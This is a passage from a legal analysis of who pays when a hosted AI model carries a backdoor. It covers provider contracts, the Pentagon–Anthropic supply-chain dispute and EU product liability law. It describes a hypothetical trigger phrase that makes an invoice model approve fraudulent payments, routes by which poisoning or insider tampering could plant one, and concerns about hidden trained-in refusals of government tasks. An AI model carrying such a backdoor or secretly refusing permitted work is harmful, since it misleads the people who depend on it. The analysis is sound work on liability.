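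An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs if an outsider sues them. All three providers indemnify builders against claims that the provider's services infringe intellectual property rights. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend this to intellectual property claims about the model's output. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that AWS added three services to its list of indemnified AI services in August. These indemnities don't help the invoice firm, because its customer is complaining about stolen money.

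The builder's promises are broader. Under the OpenAI agreement, the builder covers outsiders' claims related to its application. Suppose the customer who lost $400,000 sued OpenAI directly and won. OpenAI could then demand the $400,000 from the invoice firm, even though the firm did not make the backdoored model. The 12-month cap would not protect the firm, because all three contracts exempt indemnities from the cap.

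AWS's indemnity is at least as broad, since it covers any claim about the builder's use of the service. Anthropic's narrower indemnity covers claims related to the builder's inputs, which could include the thief's invoice, except to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the contract or violation of the law. OpenAI's clause has no such exception. California courts are reluctant to read a generally worded indemnity as covering the other side's own active negligence, so the firm would have a defence, but it would have to persuade a court to apply that rule to avoid paying.

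### How the four routes affect the cap

If the provider planted the backdoor itself, the liability cap should not apply. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifts the cap for wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, but they limit liability only as far as the law permits. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also invalidates clauses that limit damages for wilful injury.

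Irish law, which governs these contracts for most European customers, treats fraud similarly. In *Pearson v. Dublin Corporation* (1907), contractors had relied on false information about an underground wall, although their contract required them to check such details themselves. The House of Lords, then Ireland's highest court, held that this clause could not defeat a claim for fraud. If the firm could prove that its provider had planted the backdoor and lied about it, it could seek the whole $400,000 under either law.

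The California court left companies free to cap damages for a breach of contract that violates no separate legal duty. A provider that knowingly served a cheaper model than it had promised might therefore keep its cap unless the firm could prove fraud as well as the broken promise, for example by showing that the provider had lied about which model was running.

The outcome is much less certain if an insider was involved. OpenAI's exception covers "a party's" wilful misconduct, and section 1668 concerns a person's own fraud or wilful injury. A provider whose engineer worked with the thief would argue that the engineer acted against the company. In *HIH Casualty v. Chase Manhattan Bank* (2003), an English case that an Irish court might consider, the House of Lords held that a company would need very clear words to exclude liability for its agent's fraud, but did not decide whether it could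 do so at all. Anthropic's general reference to tort may not be clear enough, which would help the builder if the engineer's act counted as Anthropic's.

The firm might have a stronger claim based on how the engineer got access. OpenAI promises to follow a published set of security measures. If it broke that promise, its exclusion of indirect losses no longer applies, but the cap still does. The firm could then recover $30,000 without having to prove that a stolen payment is a direct loss.

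If an outsider poisoned the training data, the provider would probably be negligent at most, and courts usually enforce caps on liability for ordinary negligence between businesses. In *Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems* (2012), a company that made food disinfection equipment accused a laboratory of botching a study of the equipment. A California appeal court enforced the laboratory's limit on liability against claims for negligence and breach of contract. A developer that missed some poisoned web pages would have a similar defence.

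Gross negligence would lift OpenAI's cap, but it is much harder to prove. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court described it as a lack of even slight care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. Poisoned documents in ordinary prose are hard to find, so a developer that filtered its data and scanned its model would clearly not be grossly negligent. A developer that ignored a warning about specific poisoned pages might be. If the developer found the harvest phrase and kept selling the model without telling anyone, the firm could also allege fraud for losses after that date. The provider's internal record of when it learned of the backdoor could therefore be worth $370,000 to the firm.

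What a builder can recover can also depend on its location. For customers in the EU, AWS doesn't apply its caps and exclusions to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. AWS revised these clauses for EU customers in September 2025, according to its *What's Changed* (2026). In Japan, AWS recognises that its cap may be void for such conduct under Article 90 of the Civil Code, which concerns public policy. If so, AWS's terms raise the cap only by the minimum needed to make it lawful. An American customer has to rely on whatever limits the law governing its contract imposes.

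If an intermediary changed "hold" to "approve", the provider delivered what it had promised, and the firm's claim is against the intermediary. A firm that used an unauthorised reseller may have no contract with the provider at all. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval, and OpenAI forbids customers from buying or selling API keys. Even buying from an authorised reseller can be a problem, because OpenAI caps its liability at the amount the customer "paid to OpenAI". Read literally, that wording sets the cap at zero for a builder that paid only a reseller. A court might not read it that way, but a builder should have the wording corrected before it signs.

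### When a cloud company hosts someone else's model

AWS's Bedrock service offers models from many developers, and which company is responsible depends on who sells the model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells the Claude models there, under its own terms. Similarly, the terms Anthropic (2024) published for Claude on Google's Vertex platform were a contract between Anthropic and the customer. A builder that pays through a large cloud company may therefore have to bring a claim against the developer.

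AWS sells the Qwen models, but Alibaba developed them, and AWS labels them "Third-Party Content". Under the AWS customer agreement, third-party content is not part of the "Services". AWS gives no warranty for it, and its promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims covers only the Services. Google Cloud likewise lists only Google's own foundation models under its indemnity for generative AI. Alibaba also disclaims warranties and most liability for the Qwen3 models through their Apache 2.0 licence.

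If poisoned data had made a Qwen model respond to the harvest phrase, AWS would say that the defect was in Alibaba's content, and Alibaba would point to its licence. The firm would have paid AWS for a model that neither company takes responsibility for. AWS's position would be weaker if one of its engineers had altered the weights or the serving program, because running the model is AWS's own service. The firm would therefore need to find out how the backdoor got in. Since Alibaba publishes the weights, an investigator could at least test whether the published copy also responds to the phrase.

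### What the terms allow a builder to test

None of the three contracts expressly bans testing for backdoors, and testing a model with ordinary invoices should be safe. Other tests are riskier. OpenAI forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its service, which could cover trying to extract hidden instructions. It also forbids bypassing safety measures, so screening with BEAT's harmful prompts could look like a violation. Under OpenAI's agreement, a builder that breaks these rules loses its protection against claims for indirect loss.

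AWS allows benchmarks and evaluations but requires anyone who runs one to give it all the information needed to repeat the test. This rule is sensible for speed comparisons but could be a serious drawback for backdoor tests, because BEAT depends on keeping its probe secret from a hostile provider.

The builder also gets little information. Once a year, OpenAI will supply a copy of an independent audit of its security policies and controls, but the audit does not examine the weights. OpenAI also promises to notify customers if an update materially reduces the service's functionality, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. An update that added the harvest phrase would not visibly reduce functionality, so even an honest provider would have no reason to send a notice.

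### Terms worth negotiating

Large customers can get different terms. A version of its agreement that OpenAI offered to US government buyers made later material changes to its policies binding only if the customer agreed to them. Google Cloud refers to separately signed versions of its agreement. In OpenAI's standard contract, the order form overrides everything else, so it is the natural place for special terms. A builder that handles payments could ask for the following:

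- **A fixed model version.** The contract would give the hash of the weights and say how long the provider must keep that version available.
- **Notice of changes and incidents.** The provider would announce any change to the weights, the serving program or its standing instructions before making it. It would also report a suspected backdoor within, say, 72 hours, so that the firm could stop automatic approvals.
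- **Records.** The provider would keep request logs for at least a year, instead of OpenAI's default of up to 30 days, and preserve them once the firm reports a loss.
- **Audit and testing rights.** An outside auditor could scan the weights on the provider's machines, using the firm's own invoices, and the firm could run agreed backdoor tests without risking suspension.
- **A higher cap and a definition of direct loss.** The contract would set the cap at, say, $1 million and count misdirected payments, and compensation to customers for them, as direct losses. Without that definition, the higher cap could be useless.
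- **A fair indemnity.** The firm would not have to cover claims caused by the provider's model, staff or servers.

A firm that spends $30,000 a year is unlikely to get all of this. It should probably ask first for incident notices and longer log storage, which cost the provider little and don't require it to accept more liability. Insurance against payment fraud could cover some of the remaining loss, if the policy doesn't exclude errors by AI systems.

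### Are the caps reasonable?

Providers have a good case for some limit on what builders can recover. They sell the same model, often at the same price, for writing birthday poems and for moving money, and they can't see how much each customer has at risk. The builder can, and it decides whether a wrong answer can release a payment. A phone call would have prevented the invoice loss at almost no cost.

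A backdoor could also harm many customers at once. If 1,000 similar firms used the model and each lost $400,000, the total would be $400 million, while the provider would collect $30 million a year in fees from them. If the losses were unrelated and each firm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of one each year, the provider could cover the average cost by charging each firm $400 more a year, or 1.3 percent of its fees. But it could not safely price a loss that hits every firm in the same week, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is.

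Builders reply that the cap protects the only party able to inspect the model. In the same disaster, the provider would owe its 1,000 customers at most $30 million, so it has a financial reason to prevent only a small part of the harm. Its reputation gives it another reason, but a weak one if private arbitration keeps the cause of the losses secret. Most builders also can't get better terms by switching providers, because the main providers' contracts are so similar.

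The providers' argument is convincing when they have looked for backdoors and missed one, but much less so when they haven't looked. A better contract would make the cap depend on the provider's conduct. The cap could stay at a year's fees if the provider had scanned the version in question and reported the results, and rise to ten times that amount if it had not, with an overall limit for losses from the same backdoor. If the invoice firm asked for the scan report and the provider had none, the firm could then recover up to $300,000 without having to prove what went wrong in training.

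## The Pentagon and Anthropic: may a customer exclude a supplier over a black-box model?

A customer that can't inspect a model or negotiate better terms can still stop buying it. In March 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went further by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring contractors from using its Claude models in their work for the Department. One of its stated reasons was that Claude might contain backdoors. Nobody found one, and two federal courts disagreed about whether the Department had acted lawfully.

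### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself could identify a target and launch a strike.

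In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with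 Anthropic.

The formal designation followed on 3 March and relied on two procurement statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under § 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, which it filed on 9 March.

### What Anthropic could do after delivery

The Department's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the Department would be operating a black box that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Anthropic would need access to the running model to change it during an operation, but would need access only before delivery to hide a backdoor.

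The Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on its own systems and through partner companies' platforms. All the evidence on access indicated that once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Department or a main contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The two limits on use were therefore only promises in a contract, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and it could not directly see whether the Department kept to them.

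The invoice firm, which reaches its model through an API, has much less control over what it uses:

| | Claude Gov on the Department's systems | A model behind an ordinary API |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer or host see prompts? | Anthropic cannot | the provider can |
| Who can change or stop the running model? | not Anthropic | the provider |
| Who decides when a new version goes into use? | the Department | usually the provider |
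| Who tests a new version first? | the Department and cloud companies | the provider, and customers only if it gives them early access |
| Could the weights contain hidden behaviour on delivery or release? | yes | yes |

The Department had a real concern in the last row. Anthropic openly trains some restrictions into its models. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes training that stops Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and further training on a written set of principles. A developer could train in unannounced restrictions the same way, and a customer could not find them simply by inspecting the weights.

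The government came to rely on this point alone. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the final arguments in California, the government had written that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that it feared Anthropic would deliver a new version it had "poisoned".

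Anthropic replied that it could not push an update onto the Department's systems. It had to train a new model, and the Department and its cloud providers tested every new model before approving it. They sent the model prompts that resembled real uses and compared its answers with those of earlier models and people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

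That conclusion concerns the evidence in one case. The government could have made the better argument that tests with realistic prompts can miss a rare trigger, as the invoice firm's did. But the Department, unlike the firm, knows which uses are in dispute. It could give a new version of the model several hundred surveillance and targeting tasks, which would probably reveal a hidden refusal quickly. A backdoor with a secret trigger would be much harder to find this way. Michael's memo did not explain how Anthropic might have planted one.

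### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco decided the § 3252 case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model. It had begun an audit for malicious or unintended changes to the Anthropic technology it already used, and did not claim to have found any wrongdoing. The government said Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the Department no longer trusted it.

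Under § 3252, a supply-chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. She pointed out that many technology suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. The government had not explained why a company that openly insisted on two restrictions would turn to secret sabotage. Lin concluded that asking difficult questions or negotiating stubbornly does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

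The Department had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to determine that milder measures were not reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He said that none were available but did not list any he had considered. The Department's own rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it used Michael's instead.

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the two restrictions had been in place for two years without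 any recorded concern. The government had also written that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed, so by its own account signing would not have removed the concern.

The government's other dealings with Anthropic made its fear of the company harder to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called Anthropic a threat. The day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

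Anthropic also won on due process, the right to a fair procedure. It had no chance to answer the Department's technical claims beforehand, and Lin thought the company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it controlled deployed models. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

According to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, the court entered final judgment and vacated the designation, so it no longer has legal effect. Lin wrote that the Department remained free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

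### The D.C. Circuit's majority and dissent

On 25 September 2026, a panel of the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk.

The majority relied on three facts. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to keep it from doing things the company doesn't want it to do. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

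This argument concerns reliability and doesn't depend on a backdoor or a plan for sabotage. It has a gap because the opinion's examples of trained-in limits, such as the one on biological weapons, are not the two limits in the contract, and the California evidence was that Anthropic could not technically enforce those two. The majority's conclusion is more convincing as a prediction about later versions. A company that already trains some limits into its models could add others, and the Department might discover them only when a task failed.

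The legal question was whether this kind of risk counts under § 4713. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that this definition requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains why the majority disagreed. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, so the definition depends on Anthropic's conduct regardless of its motives.

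The majority also held that judges owe the Department more deference on assessments of national security. A deferring court asks whether the Department had a reasonable basis for its judgment, not whether the judges agree with it. Deference matters a great deal when the evidence concerns a future version of a model, which nobody can test yet.

Both constitutional claims failed. The majority found that the Department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to respond. It also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

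Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition. According to CCIA, she used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's history, and concluded that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction would pose not just a risk but a certainty of manipulation as soon as the Department considered that restriction unreasonable. An ordinary licence condition, stated openly in the contract, could then count as a supply-chain risk.

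The text offers some support for both readings. It helps the majority that "maliciously" applies to only one item in the list and that a supplier can extract data without malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, so it is natural to read it as something similar. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

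### How the statutes and the evidence differed

The two courts applied different laws:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Final, general term for the conduct | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Who can exclude a supplier | the Secretary of War, from national security systems | the head of an agency |
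| Milder measures | the Secretary must find that none is reasonably available | the agency head must find the same |
| Warning to the supplier | the statute requires none | notice and a chance to respond, which an urgent security interest can delay |
| Court | federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Anthropic won | the Department won |

The wording explains part of the disagreement. A supplier that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary committing subversion, but easier to describe as a person who manipulates how a product works, if manipulation needs no bad motive. A judge could therefore consistently accept both rulings on the definition.

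The courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Judge Lin noted that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing in the record suggested malice. The D.C. majority treated refusals of government requests as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with official work. Lin also considered it important that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the disputed operation. The majority gave more weight to the uncertainty that the episode had caused.

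The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Department reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The rulings differ partly because the courts were not reviewing identical measures. Lin also reviewed the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic, which the two men had announced in openly hostile posts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about what the Department and its contractors could use.

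### The appeals

On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's main argument, that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's warning that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive.

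The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

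The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin gave her final ruling in August.

For now, the Department can use § 4713 to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment removes the separate § 3252 designation but cannot lift the § 4713 exclusion, because only the D.C. Circuit can review that exclusion.

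### The case for the Department

Buyers don't normally have to prove that a part is defective before they stop using it. The Department could not verify what was in Claude's weights, and the available methods for finding backdoors miss some even when testers have the weights. A supplier that is wrongly excluded loses money, but people may die if a model fails during a military operation, so it can be reasonable to exclude a supplier on fairly weak evidence.

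The supplier's motive also makes little difference to a soldier who needs an answer. Claude might refuse a task because of sabotage, an accident of training or a sincere ethical principle, and the task would fail in each case. A law that required proof of bad intent would leave the Department relying on a product it expected to fail.

Ending its own contract might not have stopped the Department from using Claude, because contractors build the model into software they sell to the Department. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and noted that Michael's memo had not raised the problem. But the general concern is sensible, because a customer that distrusts a model needs to know where else in its supply chain the model is running.

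### The case for Anthropic

If the Department may exclude a supplier because its model is a black box, it may exclude every supplier of a closed model. The government's concession that Claude was no riskier than the others therefore seriously weakens the technical case for excluding Anthropic. By replacing Claude with another closed model, the Department would gain a supplier that agrees to its terms, which is a legitimate thing to want, but it would be no better able to rule out a backdoor.

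Anthropic's openness was also weak evidence that it planned sabotage. A company that planned to hide restrictions in its model could have signed the contract and kept quiet. By refusing publicly, Anthropic gave the Department good reason to test the next version of the model closely. If suppliers learn that stating a limit can lead to exclusion, some may stop stating their limits, and customers will then know less about what they are buying.

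The Department also had milder options. It could have kept using a version it had already tested, since a deployed model does not change by itself, and refused new versions until it was satisfied with them. It could have asked for an independent audit of the weights and technical proof that the delivered model was the audited one. Or it could have accepted Amodei's offer to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic estimated that the Department's full set of measures against it would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, so the Department had good reason to consider these options first.

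Anthropic has the better case on the technical question. Nobody contradicted its evidence that it could not interfere with a running model. The risk of hidden behaviour in a new version is real, but it applies to every closed model, so it is a reason to demand audits and fixed versions from all suppliers rather than to exclude one. The Department's better argument is that Anthropic insisted on limits the Department would not accept. That may be a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is a disagreement about who decides how the military uses AI and provides no evidence of hidden behaviour in Claude.

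### What exclusion does for other customers

A private business needs no special statute to drop a supplier. The invoice firm can stop using its provider whenever its contract allows. It doesn't have to prove anything about the model or give the reasons that these laws require of a government department that uses them.

Switching providers helps only if the firm has some reason to trust the new one more. If it knows nothing about the risk of a backdoor at either company, it pays for the change without any reason to think the move makes it safer. A provider that agrees to an audit of its weights, or lets customers keep a tested version of the model, would give the firm a good reason to move.

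Neither ruling decides who pays when a backdoor causes harm. The two statutes deal with what the government may buy and from whom, and no injured customer was before either court. If the invoice firm dropped its provider after the theft, it would avoid a second loss but would not recover the $400,000. Showing a court that the government had designated the provider a supply-chain risk would also help the firm little, because the D.C. Circuit upheld such an exclusion although nobody had shown that the model contained a backdoor.

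## European Union law: the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act

From 9 December 2026, European Union law makes companies pay for certain kinds of harm from defective software even if nobody was careless. If the invoice firm and its customers were in the EU, then under these rules the private user who lost $3,000 worth of files would probably have a claim against both the firm and the provider, but the business customer that lost $400,000 would have no claim.

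The rules come from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered (EU) 2024/2853 and usually called the Product Liability Directive. The original text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives that date. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Reed Smith, a correction changed this to "after December 8", so the rules also cover products placed on the market on 9 December.

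Each member state must pass its own law to implement a directive. About four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Reed Smith counted twelve more states with drafts, seven at an earlier stage, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) with no known progress. Germany appears to have passed its law since then, because *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) tells German readers that the new law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria is late, as its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

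The delay matters to victims because a person generally can't sue a private company under a directive that their country has not turned into national law. An Austrian user might have to rely on the old law, which courts would read in line with the directive as far as they could. The user might also have a claim against the Austrian state for the delay.

Older products stay under the 1985 directive (Article 21), which did not mention software or lost data. If the firm launched its assistant in spring 2026 and the provider released the backdoored model in January 2027, the user might have a claim under the new rules only against the provider. The firm's assistant would count as a new product only if switching to the new model "substantially modified" it (recital 40). The rest of this section assumes that both products reached the market after the deadline.

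### Is a hosted model a product?

Article 4(1) of the Product Liability Directive includes software in its definition of a product. Under Recital 13, in the preamble, this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A provider therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that it sells only access.

It could argue that it sells information, since the same recital excludes information such as the contents of an e-book. This argument is weak when the model's answer makes other software delete files, because the user is complaining about what the system did, and the recital gives damage that software causes "through its execution" as a reason for covering software.

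The invoice firm is the manufacturer of the assistant, and the hosted model is probably a component of it. A component is any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected with it, and the term includes related services (Article 4(4)). A "related service" is a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions (Article 4(3)). The assistant can't read an invoice without the model, so the model would probably be a component even if a court regarded it as a service. No court has yet ruled on the question.

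Article 8(1) of the Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The firm meets the integration condition because it wrote the code that calls the API. If the provider is outside the EU, the user can also claim from an importer or from the provider's authorised representative in the EU. Article 54 of the AI Act requires most non-EU model developers to appoint such a representative, who may therefore face product liability claims.

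### Why the lost files count and the lost money does not

Article 6(1) covers only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. This settles the old disagreement about whether lost data is property damage, at least for private data.

The private user's files are in the third category, and compensation includes the cost of restoring them (recital 20). A user who could restore them from a backup for free would have no loss to claim. The exclusion of professional data is also stricter than the one for property. The Directive covers a laptop used for both work and family photographs, but not a file used for both (recital 22). Someone who uses an invoice assistant may well have work documents among the deleted files, and could not claim the cost of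 restoring those.

The business customer has no claim under the directive for two reasons. Only natural persons (people, not companies) have a right to compensation (Article 5(1)). And stolen money is a "pure economic loss", which does not by itself give rise to liability (recital 24). A private person who lost $400,000 in the same way would therefore have no claim either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points to the same limit in the case of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

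The business customer can still sue under national contract or negligence law, which the directive leaves alone (Article 2(4)).

### What the private user has to prove

The user must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage (Article 10(1)). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires (Article 7(1)). The test is what the public at large may expect, and a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe (recitals 30 and 31), so a line in the terms telling customers to check every output would not be enough to protect the firm or its provider.

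Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety (Article 7(2)(f)), and a security vulnerability can by itself be a defect (recital 32). The public can expect an invoice reader not to delete a user's files when a stranger's document contains four particular words, even though a provider could fairly say that nobody expects a language model to be free of mistakes.

One successful case could help many other victims. If a product has been proven defective, a court may find others from the same production series defective without examining them (recital 30). All customers of a model version use the same weights, so it would make sense to treat that version as one series, though the recital was written for physical goods such as medical devices.

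If the user presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has (Article 9). This could include request logs, scan reports and the version history. The court can also require the defendant to compile documents that don't exist yet (recital 42). It must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. A provider would probably resist handing over the model's weights, but an independent expert could test them on the provider's machines.

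The duty to disclose evidence applies to defendants, and the directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties (recital 43), so a user who sues only the invoice firm may not get the provider's records. The duty also covers only evidence that the defendant still has. If the provider deleted its logs after 30 days under its ordinary policy, it may have nothing left to disclose.

Several presumptions make the user's task easier. The court must presume a defect in any of these cases (Article 10(2)):

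- The defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An invoice reader that deletes personal files seems close enough to qualify. This would usually be sufficient for a claim against the invoice firm, because the user has to show only that the assistant was defective, not whether a backdoor, a prompt injection or a router caused the malfunction.

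It is harder to show that the provider's model was defective, since the fault could lie elsewhere in the assistant. Article 10(4) may help if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, because the user then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and states that a claimant need not explain an AI system's inner workings. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make the Article 10(4) presumption easier to obtain, but Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows them to do so.

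The user has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible (Article 16). This helps victims of backdoors, who may notice the missing files at once but learn about the backdoor much later. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market (Article 17).

### Defences along the four routes

If the provider planted the backdoor, it has no realistic defence. The invoice firm is liable too, although it didn't know about the backdoor and couldn't inspect the weights. Under Article 12(1), the user can claim the full $3,000 from either company. The thief's part in the attack doesn't reduce what the companies owe, because Article 13(1) rules out reductions for the acts of third parties. Recital 55 covers a similar case, in which someone exploits a security vulnerability.

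If an insider altered the model after its release, the provider might argue that the product was safe when it went on the market. Manufacturers normally have this defence (Article 11(1)(c)), but they lose it if the defect comes from software or updates within their control (Article 11(2)). Control includes the ability to supply updates (Article 4(5)(b)), so a provider that runs the model on its own servers and can replace it at any time has control even if it never authorised the insider's edit.

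A provider has its best chance of escaping liability when the backdoor came from poisoned training data. A company is not liable if it proves that, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect (Article 11(1)(e)). The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the company's own knowledge (recital 52), so the defence fails if a published method would have found the backdoor, even if the provider had never heard of that method.

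The proofs about undetectable backdoors don't help the provider much, because a fixed phrase is far easier to detect. After the loss, an expert could test the stored weights with the scanners that existed at the time. If one of them found the harvest phrase, the defence would fail.

Timing also works against providers of hosted models. For a product that stays within the manufacturer's control, recital 52 refers to the state of knowledge during the whole period of control. If the provider released the model in January, researchers published a suitable scanner in March and the user lost the files in June, the provider probably couldn't rely on what was known in January. Article 11 is less clear, because it includes the time of release as an alternative.

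The invoice firm could try the same defence, but its lack of access to the weights probably wouldn't count, because the test is whether science could have discovered the defect, regardless of what the firm itself was able to check. This is harsh on the firm, but it makes sense from the point of view of the user, who had no say in which model the firm bought.

The defence also varies by country. Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude it and add new exclusions for particular types of product. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products. A user in Finland could therefore get compensation for harm caused by a poisoned model when a user in Germany could not get it for the same harm.

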